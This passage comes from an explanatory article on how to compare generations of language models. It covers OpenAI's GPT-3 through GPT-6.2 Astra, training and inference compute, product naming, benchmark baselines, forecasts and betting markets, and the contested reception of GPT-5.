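# The step from GPT-4 to its successors: how to judge progress between generations of language models

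## What separates one generation of language models from the next?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI opened to the public in November 2022, runs on such models, as do Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The companies release new models every few months and number them much like software versions. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was so much better than its predecessors that people expected GPT-5 to improve on it as much as it had improved on GPT-3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and disappointed many users, although by several measures it improved by about that much. Much of the disagreement comes from different views of what counts as a generation and which older model to compare with the new one.

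### How training makes a model

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model calculates how probable each possible next token is given the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The calculation uses the model's weights, a very large collection of numbers set during training. The weights stay fixed while people use the model, so correcting GPT-4 in a conversation doesn't change them.

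Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. The developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model, much of it from the internet. At each point the model predicts the next token, and the training software compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. The loss is the average error of these predictions, so lower is better. The model learns things like the capital of Peru and the rules of French grammar because they help with prediction, without anyone programming them in. Developers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

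Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, which is not quite the same as answering questions, so developers train it further. In fine-tuning, they use a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material, such as examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes pretraining followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the scores reflect what people prefer. On multiple-choice exam questions, the model did equally well on average with and without this feedback, and OpenAI concluded that the skill came mainly from pretraining.

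Reinforcement learning played a larger role in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. OpenAI previewed its first, o1, in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied GPT-5, the models learn through this training to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Weight-based training is a convenient name for all these methods, from pretraining to reinforcement learning, because each improves a model by changing its weights.

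### What can improve while the weights stay the same

A developer can also get better results from weights it already has, most simply by using more computation for each answer. This inference compute grows with the length of the model's reasoning and the number of attempts it makes. In June 2025 OpenAI began selling o3-pro, a version of its reasoning model o3 that reasons for longer. Expert reviewers preferred it to o3 in every category they tested, although the two products share the same underlying model, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

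Developers can also reduce how long a model thinks. In January 2026 OpenAI cut GPT-5.2's thinking time in ChatGPT because users preferred faster replies. It accidentally cut thinking time for the "Extended" setting too, and restored it on 4 February. Someone who compared ChatGPT's answers from December and late January could have noticed a difference that training did not cause.

Generations can also differ in the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, combines a model with a scaffold that lets it open files, run a program, read the error message and try again. OpenAI updated the Codex scaffold on the same day that it announced GPT-6 Astra. The announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that web tasks finished 1.9 times as fast as before. That figure covers the new model and the new scaffold together, so we can't infer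 from it how much the new weights contributed.

Reinforcement learning changes a reasoning model's weights so that longer reasoning produces better answers, but the gain appears only when the model uses the extra computation on each answer. A high score for a reasoning model therefore reflects both better weights and more inference compute. Separating their effects requires a test such as running the same model at several levels of effort.

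### OpenAI's models from GPT-3 to GPT-6.2

| Model | Release | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Performed many tasks from a written prompt, without retraining |
| GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT | 2022 (ChatGPT in November) | A chatbot open to the public |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Large gains on exams; accepted images as well as text |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | A faster GPT-4 model that also handled speech |
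| o1 | September 2024 (preview) | OpenAI's first reasoning model |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | OpenAI's largest model up to then |
| o3 | April 2025 | A stronger reasoning model, with tools |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | A fast model and a reasoning model behind one name |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 | November 2025 to July 2026 | Frequent updates, some only for coding |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | OpenAI's largest training run up to then |
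| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Somewhat better results at much lower cost |

Anthropic's main models of 2026 run from Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, and Google's run from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4.

GPT-4 came out 1,020 days after GPT-3, GPT-5 came out 877 days after GPT-4, and GPT-6 Astra came out 392 days after GPT-5. These shrinking gaps would show that progress had sped up sharply if each new whole number marked the same amount of progress.

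### A name, or a step in training compute

People use "generation" to mean either a product name with a new number or a large rise in training compute. Commentators waiting for GPT-5 often had a rise of roughly a hundredfold in mind. Up to GPT-4, the two senses agreed closely enough that nobody had to choose between them. Even then, outsiders had to estimate GPT-4's training compute, because OpenAI withheld that figure and the model's size, citing competition and safety.

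The two senses of "generation" clearly differed for GPT-4.5. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet in Research Preview* (2025) reported that OpenAI had trained it with more computing power and data than any of its earlier releases. By compute, it could reasonably be called the next generation, but OpenAI named it GPT-4.5 rather than GPT-5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) explained that the company was now improving models in two ways, by scaling up pretraining, as in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, and by scaling up reasoning, as in o1 and the small model o3-mini.

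In the scores OpenAI published with GPT-4.5, that bigger model did better than o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on factual questions but worse in mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, GPT-4o got 9.3%, GPT-4.5 got 36.7% and o3-mini got 87.3%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o3-mini got 15% and GPT-4.5 got 62.5%, which was also higher than GPT-4o's score.

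The full o3 followed in April 2025, two days after GPT-4.1. Its name contained no GPT number, yet it was far stronger than GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 at mathematics and programming. The newsletter Understanding AI argued that GPT-4.5 was "the model everyone was expecting to be called GPT-5", and that OpenAI should probably have given the name to o1, which delivered the dramatic improvement. This is one writer's judgement, but the AIME scores lend it considerable support.

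By then OpenAI had other plans for the name GPT-5. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in February 2025 that GPT-5 would be "a system that integrates a lot of our technology", including o3. The system released in August had a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router, software that sends each request to one or the other. According to OpenAI, the router chooses based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions of the models handled further requests.

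Two people could thus ask GPT-5 the same question on the same day and get answers from models of quite different strength. Programmers who used GPT-5 through OpenAI's API, the interface for building software on its models, did not go through a router. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025) specifies that "GPT-5" in the API means only the reasoning model. The scores OpenAI published for developers are for that model at high reasoning effort, so they are a poor guide to what the fast model in ChatGPT could do.

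In June 2026 OpenAI said that a model's number identifies its generation, while the words Sol, Terra and Luna mark tiers of capability (*Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, 2026). Read literally, this puts GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in different generations although they appeared about two months apart, which is a very loose use of the word. The trade publication Techzine, which considers naming conventions subjective, called GPT-5.6 "emphatically not a new GPT-4 or o1". The main gain from a point release can also be a lower price. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI figures in Rojas (2026), *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

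With GPT-6 Astra, a new generation name again seems to go with a large increase in training compute. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap", and that the company described its training run as its largest so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI training). The number of chips alone isn't enough to calculate training compute, which also depends on how long the chips ran and how much of their capacity the run used.

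"Generation" can sensibly cover any major step in a model line, whether marked by a new version number, a large rise in training compute, or both. It helps to specify which is meant whenever the answer depends on it.

### Which older model to compare with

Any claim that a model improved depends on the measure used, and for GPT-5 there were several. OpenAI published scores for GPT-5, o3 and GPT-4.1 on dozens of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Five of them are enough to show the problem. The two reasoning models, GPT-5 and o3, ran at high effort.

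| Benchmark | GPT-5 | o3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 94.6% | 88.9% | 46.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 85.7% | 83.3% | 66.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 74.9% | 69.1% | 54.6% |
| τ²-bench airline (customer service with tools) | 62.6% | 64.8% | 56.0% |
| LongFact-Concepts (share of factual claims that are wrong; lower is better) | 1.0% | 5.2% | 0.7% |

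In mathematics, GPT-5 scored 48 points higher than GPT-4.1 but just under 6 points higher than o3, so whether it looks like a leap or a routine update depends on which model it is compared with. On the airline test, GPT-5 did slightly worse than o3.

Comparing GPT-5 with o3 makes GPT-5's progress look small in mathematics but large in the row on factual errors. OpenAI advertised that GPT-5 made about 80% fewer factual errors than o3, but o3 had been unusually prone to them. GPT-4.1, a model without long reasoning, already had an error rate of 0.7%.

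The right baseline depends on what you want to know. Comparing GPT-5 with o3 shows what OpenAI added in the four months since its previous best reasoning model, which is what matters to someone who was already using o3 every day. For someone who had never used a reasoning model, the right baseline is the later GPT-4 models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. That comparison also includes the effect of extra inference compute, since neither of them reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI presented GPT-5's fast model as the successor to GPT-4o and its reasoning model as the successor to o3.

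GPT-4 as it stood in March 2023 is the only suitable baseline for judging whether the step to GPT-5 matched the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, because each step then covers everything between one whole-number version and the next. This is also the hardest comparison to make. OpenAI's table for developers has no column for the original GPT-4 and includes none of the academic benchmarks in the main table of the GPT-4 report, so somebody has to run the old model on the new tests.

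Memories of GPT-4's debut can mislead here, because OpenAI compared it with GPT-3.5, not GPT-3. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored around the 10th percentile of test takers and GPT-4, released less than four months after ChatGPT, scored around the 90th. People who found GPT-5 a small step from o3 were making much the same comparison, between a new model and its most recent predecessor, and by that standard GPT-4 does look like the bigger jump. But the tests were different, and o3 had left less room for improvement on several of those used for GPT-5.

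Sometimes a new model's obvious predecessor does not exist. There was never a GPT-5.3 Thinking, so OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) uses GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main baseline. Old models also disappear from ChatGPT. OpenAI removed GPT-4o in February 2026 and scheduled GPT-4.5 for removal in June and o3 in August, so ordinary ChatGPT users who want to compare these models with GPT-6 Astra must rely mostly on memory.

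## What was expected of GPT-4's successor, and how was GPT-5 received?

People began guessing about GPT-5 within weeks of GPT-4's release, and some expected very little of it. In April 2023, a forum user who had tried GPT-4 through Microsoft's Bing asked whether GPT-5 would be "barely noticeable". The user thought GPT-4 was a much smaller step from GPT-3 than GPT-3 had been from GPT-2, and found that it kept failing puzzles from a mathematics circle for twelve-year-olds. Someone replied that Bing had reportedly switched its default mode to GPT-3.5 to save money, so this early forecast may have been based on GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4.

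### Forecasts before the launch

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist had earlier been sceptical about GPT-4 itself. In *gpt-4 prediction*, posted in late 2022 shortly after ChatGPT came out, the blogger refused to guess what GPT-4 would be able to do, arguing that nobody can foresee the order in which skills appear. GPT-3 had become a skilled translator at a smaller size than it needed for simple arithmetic, and no GPT could yet read Morse code. The blogger was sure some later model would, but thought guessing which one would prove nothing about the model or the guesser.

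Nostalgebraist predicted that for at least a year after GPT-4 went on sale, businesses would buy it for roughly the same work as GPT-3, such as copywriting and some help with programming, and in roughly the same amounts. The blogger thought the obstacle to wider use was that nobody knew what language models were good for, and that a proper understanding of GPT-3 would be worth more than GPT-4.

The post proposed testing its prediction against OpenAI's projection of dramatic revenue growth for 2023 and 2024, since only one of the two would come true. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* (2025) lists Duolingo, Khan Academy, Stripe and Morgan Stanley among the companies that built GPT-4 into their products. The prediction looks wrong, although having more customers doesn't necessarily mean that customers are doing a new kind of work.

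OpenAI's leaders encouraged high expectations. In March 2024 Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he expected the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 to match the one between GPT-3 and GPT-4. That June Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, described a jump from a "smart high-schooler" to "Ph.D level intelligence" in about a year and a half. The software developer Allen Pike compared her timing with a remark by the investor Nat Friedman, who thought large new pretraining runs took about three years to reach the public. Murati's estimate implied a release at the end of 2025, and Friedman's implied early 2026. GPT-5 came out before both dates, but many people considered it late because Altman had been hinting at 2024.

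The Algorithmic Bridge (2024), a newsletter, described a different hope among customers and investors, that OpenAI would pull well ahead of its competitors for a third time, as it had with GPT-3 and GPT-4. A model could beat GPT-4 by any margin and still disappoint people hoping for such a lead if Google and Anthropic had improved as much.

The boldest forecast came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a bright high-school student, and argued that another jump of that size would come by 2027. Training compute was growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given result by about the same factor, so together they were equivalent to roughly a tenfold increase in compute each year. He also counted gains from "unhobbling", his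 term for letting a model use abilities it already has, for instance by giving it tools or time to reason.

A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten summarized this kind of argument as saying that if the next increase in effective compute is as large as the last one, models should improve about as much. Another commenter replied that this amounts to extending a trendline, a method of prediction with a shaky record, and doubted that "as smart as humans" was well defined. Both objections have some force. But Aschenbrenner tied his predicted jump to compute and to the year 2027, not to a product name, so the release of GPT-5 couldn't show whether he was right.

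### Betting on the size of the jump

The game developer Lars Doucet opened several markets about GPT-5 on Manifold, a website where users bet play money on future events and the price of a bet serves as an estimated probability. The most popular, *Will GPT5 show clear signs of diminishing returns?*, had 252 traders and stood at 41% in April 2025.

Doucet planned to plot GPT-5's capabilities, by every available measure, against the cost of training and running it. The market would resolve YES if cost was clearly rising faster than capability, and NO if the signs were unclear.

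Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, data or training compute, already contain diminishing returns, because each further improvement of the same size takes a larger multiple of compute. Traders soon asked whether GPT-5 would count as a YES if it simply followed these laws. Doucet ruled that it would, whatever the exact numbers, as long as the laws kept their overall form. A NO would require "some kind of paradigm shift or other fundamental breakthrough".

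That ruling made YES the normal outcome, but under the original text every unclear case still resolved to NO. This makes the 41% very hard to interpret, because a trader could have bet on NO expecting GPT-5 to be a breakthrough or expecting people to argue about it.

The two rules gave different answers for GPT-5. One trader had asked what would happen if OpenAI didn't disclose its training compute, and another, who had bet on NO, suggested using the price that OpenAI charges developers. By Obsolete's figures, a million tokens cost $37.50 on GPT-4 and $3.44 on GPT-5. GPT-5 was better and far cheaper, so the price test points to NO. Under Doucet's own ruling the answer is YES, because nothing about GPT-5 suggested that the old relation between compute and loss had broken down.

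Doucet opened a separate market only on whether the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The answer depends on how you measure the jumps. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, GPT-3 got nothing right and GPT-4 got 67%. Any successor could gain at most 33 points, so the next jump on HumanEval was certain to be smaller even before OpenAI had trained the model. Epoch AI, a research institute, later compared the three models on benchmarks that the older model in each pair had struggled with, which left the newer one room to improve.

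Another measure of progress is the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a person. Estimates by the evaluation nonprofit METR, as reported in Obsolete, rose about 33-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 27-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The second increase was smaller, but it took 29 months rather than 34, so growth per month was slightly faster. These figures could be cited in good faith to support either a YES or a NO.

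For a third Manifold market, *What will the aggregate improvement of GPT5 be over GPT4*, Doucet planned to take five benchmarks that "smart people I know" considered the most credible, calculate GPT-5's score as a percentage of GPT-4's on each, and average the results, up to a cap of 300. In his worked example, however, he averaged each model's scores before dividing.

Whether you average the scores before or after taking the ratio matters a lot when one of the old scores is near zero. On HumanEval, GPT-5's 93.4% is 139% of GPT-4's score. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests real software repairs, GPT-4 Turbo scored 2.8% and GPT-5 scored 65% in the runs that Obsolete cites, a ratio of more than 2,300%. Averaging the two ratios gives about 1,230, which the cap reduces to 300. Averaging the scores first gives 227, and HumanEval alone gives 139. The market had only three traders, and their combined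 forecast was 157.

A fixed threshold avoids these arguments. Manifold's *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) surpass 74% accuracy*, which used the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, resolved YES. But o3 had already passed that mark, so the result is little evidence of whether GPT-5 was a leap. Another Manifold market was meant to measure surprise. It compared traders' odds just before GPT-5's unveiling with their odds a month later that an AI would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by the end of 2029. Any rise would count as YES, even a fraction of a percent, so ordinary drift in the price could have decided it.

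### The launch on 7 August 2025

Altman raised expectations further in the final weeks before the launch. He said the new model had scared him, and on the eve of the launch he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station from *Star Wars*. He also compared using GPT-5 to having an adviser with a doctorate in any subject.

OpenAI promised that GPT-5 would deceive users less, make fewer things up and produce software almost instantly. The computer scientist David Bader, whom Puck interviewed for *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), described such statements as "potentially more marketing- or publicity-related" and wanted to see how the model did with millions of users. He called the gains in coding "low-hanging fruit" because Anthropic's Claude had been the better coding assistant until then.

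GPT-5's first day went badly mainly because its router broke down for much of the day, rather than because of the models themselves. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Altman admitted that the failure had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He promised to change how the router chose between models, show users which model was answering, and make it easier to turn on the reasoning model manually.

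Even when the router worked, people came away with very different impressions of GPT-5. In a post that Willison also quoted, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, pointed out that GPT-5 at high reasoning effort led the rankings of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while GPT-5 at minimal effort ranked below GPT-4.1. A user who didn't pay to choose a model could get answers at both levels of effort in a single conversation.

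OpenAI had also removed its older models from ChatGPT without warning. Many users missed GPT-4o in particular. They found GPT-5 colder, and within days more than 4,000 people signed a petition to bring the old model back (Newport, *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, 2025). Altman agreed on 8 August to let paying subscribers keep it. The Israeli newspaper Calcalist took the return of an older model as a sign of how little GPT-5 had added. This is weak evidence, because users wanted GPT-4o's way of talking and could have missed it however capable the replacement was.

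Demand for the product didn't suffer much. Altman told journalists later that month that business demand for OpenAI's models had doubled since the release. He had an obvious interest in the figure, and it doesn't measure capability, but it suggests the product hadn't failed.

### How critics and forecasters judged the model

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had argued for years that larger language models would disappoint, called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* (2025), written the day after the launch, collected similar reactions. François Fleuret of Meta said that progress had plateaued, and Marcus spoke of "a point of diminishing returns". The newsletter's author had at first called the release "surprisingly incremental" but now thought that judgment too hasty.

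Rohan Pandey, who had worked on GPT-5 at OpenAI, said that the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had each involved about a hundred times more pretraining compute, but the step to GPT-5 had not. If Pandey is right, Fleuret announced the end of scaling based on a model that hadn't been scaled up as its predecessors were. Altman said that OpenAI had mainly aimed for usefulness and low prices.

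This answer doesn't fully rebut the critics. OpenAI had more than two years and a great deal of money, and it could have built a much larger model if it had expected one to be worth the cost. It may have chosen not to because larger models no longer improved enough to justify their cost, or only because the data centres weren't ready and it had to serve hundreds of millions of users cheaply, and the launch alone isn't enough to determine which.

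In *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people* (2025), the forecaster Peter Wildeford found the benchmark gains small and the reactions of expert testers lukewarm. The mathematician Daniel Litt, for example, noticed no improvement in mathematical work. Because GPT-5 was fast and made fewer errors, Wildeford still considered it a large gain for ordinary users, about 98% of whom paid nothing. He thought the name GPT-5 suited o1 better, a view also expressed in the newsletter Understanding AI.

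Wildeford also predicted from past trends that METR would find GPT-5 able to complete, half the time, tasks that take a person 2 hours and 54 minutes, with a 90% range from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. METR measured 2 hours and 17 minutes. The range was wide enough that quite different models could have counted as "on trend", but it did exclude the sudden leap that some people had expected.

Those people had been watching o3, which OpenAI demonstrated in December 2024. Its scores were so far above expectations that reinforcement learning seemed able to improve models very quickly. Wildeford reasoned that if progress were that fast, GPT-5 would have been a much larger improvement than it was. He therefore dropped the fastest scenarios and kept 2033 as his median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. One of his readers objected that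 a result on trend should shift the median a little, because it makes both very early and very late dates less likely and the two effects don't cancel out.

METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, judged GPT-5 "somewhat above-trend", though others drew the trendline differently from the same measurement. She and Wildeford agreed that GPT-5 gave no reason to expect slower progress.

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, went much further. He thought models had improved more between GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 and o3 in April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and that anyone who inferred a slowdown from GPT-5 was fooling themselves. This is a judgement about usefulness as well as scores, and Ball gave no method for it. But his comparison correctly places most of the gain before GPT-5's release in August 2025, in models with other names.

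The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* (2025), quoted Ball approvingly but conceded that OpenAI had botched the release and overhyped the model, and that the jump from GPT-4o and o3 to GPT-5 was nothing like the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The title refers to January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model called r1. He thought investors and politicians had wildly overrated r1 because of an attractive app, good timing and a misleading story about its cost. Similar accidents, he argued, made GPT-5 look worse than it was, and people judged it by the fast model when they should have tried the reasoning one.

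### The slowdown articles and the reply to them

Within about two weeks, several prominent publications were treating the disappointment with GPT-5 as evidence about the whole field. New Scientist ran the headline "GPT-5's modest gains suggest AI progress is slowing down". Its reporter, Alex Wilkins, wrote that on many benchmarks GPT-5 improved less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3. When Obsolete asked which ones, he gave HumanEval and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, as examples. GPT-4 had already scored 86% on MMLU, so, as with HumanEval, most of the room for improvement was gone. Wilkins acknowledged that models released years apart are difficult to compare, but his headline's claim is much stronger than those two tests can support.

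In the New Yorker article, the computer scientist Cal Newport made a more substantial case. He argued that GPT-3 and GPT-4 owed their success to pretraining, but that after GPT-4 the companies found that larger pretraining runs brought smaller and smaller improvements. They turned to post-training, the further training that follows pretraining. Newport compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. He thought post-training could raise scores on particular tasks but wouldn't produce another leap like those to GPT-3 and GPT-4.

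This at least proposes a mechanism that would explain why a model could excel in competition mathematics and still feel much like its predecessor. The car analogy is its weak point, because it treats post-training as something that can only polish a model, and the AIME scores that OpenAI published for its first reasoning models suggest that it can do more. Newport based his claim that the gains didn't matter in practice partly on an informal impression from Marcus, who said that he didn't hear many companies calling their 2025 models much more useful than those of 2024.

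Newport asked whether the AI of August 2025 was "basically as good as it’s going to be for a while". One of his readers objected that this treats AI and large language models as the same thing. Progress in large language models might stall while AI keeps improving, since brains show that much more is physically possible. That is a fair point about the long run, but it helps little in predicting the next two or three years.

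The Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, told the paper that people had expected "something totally new" from GPT-5 and hadn't got it. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton found the model mid-tier across a range of tasks, but cheap and quick. The article also quoted Altman saying that chatbots were "not going to get much better", but that AI models were "still getting better at a rapid rate". Mowshowitz took the first remark to be about everyday chat, where most questions already get a good enough answer.

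Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on readiness for AGI until he resigned in 2024, told the Financial Times that it made sense for people to focus more on applications than on abstract ideas such as AGI. The paper left out his further comment that the technology was still advancing very rapidly, but added it after he complained. Obsolete called the omission "egregious" and noted that the paper hadn't marked the change as a correction, while Mowshowitz gave the paper some credit for fixing the text.

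Obsolete's main objection to all three articles was that they judged GPT-4 and GPT-5 against different baselines. Critics compared GPT-5 with rival models only months old, but remembered how GPT-4 compared with technology from before ChatGPT. The public had seen little between GPT-3 and GPT-4 until ChatGPT came out. By 2025 companies were releasing new models nearly every month, so no single release could contain several years of progress. Obsolete suspected that no later model would match GPT-4's debut unless AI systems started to automate AI research.

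Obsolete's reply is persuasive about the comparison but somewhat less so about the pace of progress. It granted that GPT-5 might represent "a relative slowdown" from what people had grown used to, and described its gain as only "potentially in the same ballpark" as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. It also admitted that benchmark scores may exaggerate usefulness. The reply showed that the articles claiming a slowdown hadn't made their case, but it didn't establish how large the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was.

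Some people who thought that AI had stalled did not regret it. Michael Rovatsos of the University of Edinburgh, writing in The Conversation (2025), suggested that GPT-5 might mark the start of a move away from ever more complicated models that no one can understand. A system that sends each request to a suitable component could be easier to control with ordinary engineering methods.

### What forecasters and officials did with the impression

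Ryan Greenblatt (2025) explained in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* why he now expected powerful AI somewhat later. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, and he forecasts when AI could fully automate AI research and development. At the beginning of 2025 he had put the chance of this at 25% by the start of 2029 and 50% by the start of 2033. In August he lowered these to about 15% and 45%.

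Greenblatt became less confident of a very early date because progress in 2025 was slower than he had thought it might be, and the mood around the launch had little to do with it. He had seen decent arguments for extremely fast progress that year, as companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning. With progress that fast, models might have been completing eight-hour tasks half the time by GPT-5's launch, on METR's scale, which was his favoured measure. GPT-5 managed a little over two hours. Progress on that scale was still faster in 2025 than before, with task length doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run.

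This is how forecasting ought to work. Greenblatt had given substantial probability to a scenario in which progress sped up dramatically, and when that didn't happen, he had to shift the probability to other scenarios. A reader on Redwood Research's blog asked whether he was reading too much into one model that OpenAI might have designed mainly to be cheap. Greenblatt answered that most of his update didn't come from GPT-5, and that a title about 2025 "as of GPT-5" might have been more accurate. His reply weakens the case for citing the post as evidence that GPT-5 disappointed the experts.

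In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), Greenblatt later raised his estimate for the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%, slightly above his original figure. He was struck by how well AI now handled very large programming jobs whose results are easy to check. He also called his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable", which is a reason not to treat any of these percentages as a measurement.

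Other people's forecasts from that period erred in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with what happened over the 18 months to October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd had a stake in the result because he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he counted his own forecasts among those that were too low.

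Some people in Washington took GPT-5's reception as support for views they already held. Two days after the launch, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong" and that predictions of mass job losses were "as overhyped as AGI itself". Dave Kasten, who works on AI safety policy, reported that many people in the capital who barely used AI were asking him what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure", though he didn't think it was one.

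Obsolete also claimed "real policy consequences", noting that soon after Sacks's post, Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China, which export controls had blocked. The Financial Times cited analysts who said that Washington had stopped regarding AGI as a risk and now wanted American chips and models to dominate the world market. But none of these accounts shows an official changing course because of GPT-5.

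The timing counts against the idea that disappointment with GPT-5 led to the sale of H20 chips to China. The day after the launch, Transformer reported that a backlog of licence applications at the Commerce Department was already delaying H20 shipments, so the sales were under way before anybody in government could have been disappointed by the model. Mowshowitz feared that the episode would mislead officials, but he also rejected the
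idea that it had caused the sales. Sacks had been making the same argument since he joined the administration, and the policy of selling as many American chips as possible was months old. In Mowshowitz's view, GPT-5 gave the policy's supporters a new talking point.

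## How far did scores rise on individual benchmarks?

New Scientist based its claim of a slowdown on HumanEval and MMLU, where GPT-4 had already scored well. A fair comparison needs tests that can distinguish GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5, and hardly any exist.

### How a benchmark produces a score

A program or a person marks each of the model's answers right or wrong, and the score is usually the share of right answers. On MMLU, the model picks one of four answers to each exam-style question and a script compares its choice with an answer key, so random guessing gets about 25%.

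The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from problems that developers had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the original problem report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. The evaluator then runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen, one to check that the problem is gone and another to check that everything else still works. The model gets credit for a task only if every test passes.

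A benchmark is informative only while models get some tasks right and some wrong, because two models that both score near zero or near 100% may still differ greatly in ability. According to Epoch AI, most tests on which GPT-3 had meaningful scores were saturated by the time GPT-5 came out. OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini, for instance, had reached 99% on HumanEval. Older models often have no scores on newer tests. SWE-bench appeared in 2023, when few people had any reason to run GPT-3 on it. Obsolete looked for GPT-4's scores on the eight main benchmarks used in a recent composite and found only one, from a later version of the model.

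### Epoch AI's comparison of the two steps

Epoch AI got around this by using different tests for each step. To capture the progress people perceived, it looked for benchmarks that the AI community cited widely at the time, especially ones the older model had struggled with. It found dramatic improvements from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

The tests for GPT-5 included GPQA Diamond, a mock AIME and MATH Level 5, which is a set of hard competition problems. Epoch couldn't get results on these three for the original March 2023 version of GPT-4, so it used the earliest version it could find. For GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, this was a minor update from June 2023. For the mock AIME, it was GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024, which OpenAI had changed much more. The later versions were presumably better than the original, so Epoch called its results a loose lower bound on the real gain.

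In Epoch AI's own tests, GPT-5 scored 91% on the mock AIME and 86% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI's table of scores by model lists GPQA Diamond scores of 35% for Claude 2, which Anthropic released four months after GPT-4, and 49% for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Claude 2's score was only ten points better than guessing. GPT-5's gain of about 50 points on GPQA Diamond over the models of 2023 is at least as large as GPT-4's 42-point gain over GPT-3 on MMLU.

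Epoch AI called its method naive. It counted raw percentage points, although going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder than from 50% to 55%. Epoch AI also thought any single comparison across several benchmarks would be subjective without much more thorough statistics.

The way Epoch chose the tests seems a bigger problem. People tend to cite a benchmark while models are improving on it and lose interest once every model has mastered it. Choosing the popular tests of a period, and favouring those on which the older model did badly, will therefore produce large gains in almost any period. Epoch followed the same rule for both steps, so it didn't favour GPT-5, but both steps were likely to look large. The comparison is good evidence that GPT-5 was far better than GPT-4, but rather weak evidence that the two steps were equally large.

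### MMLU in three units

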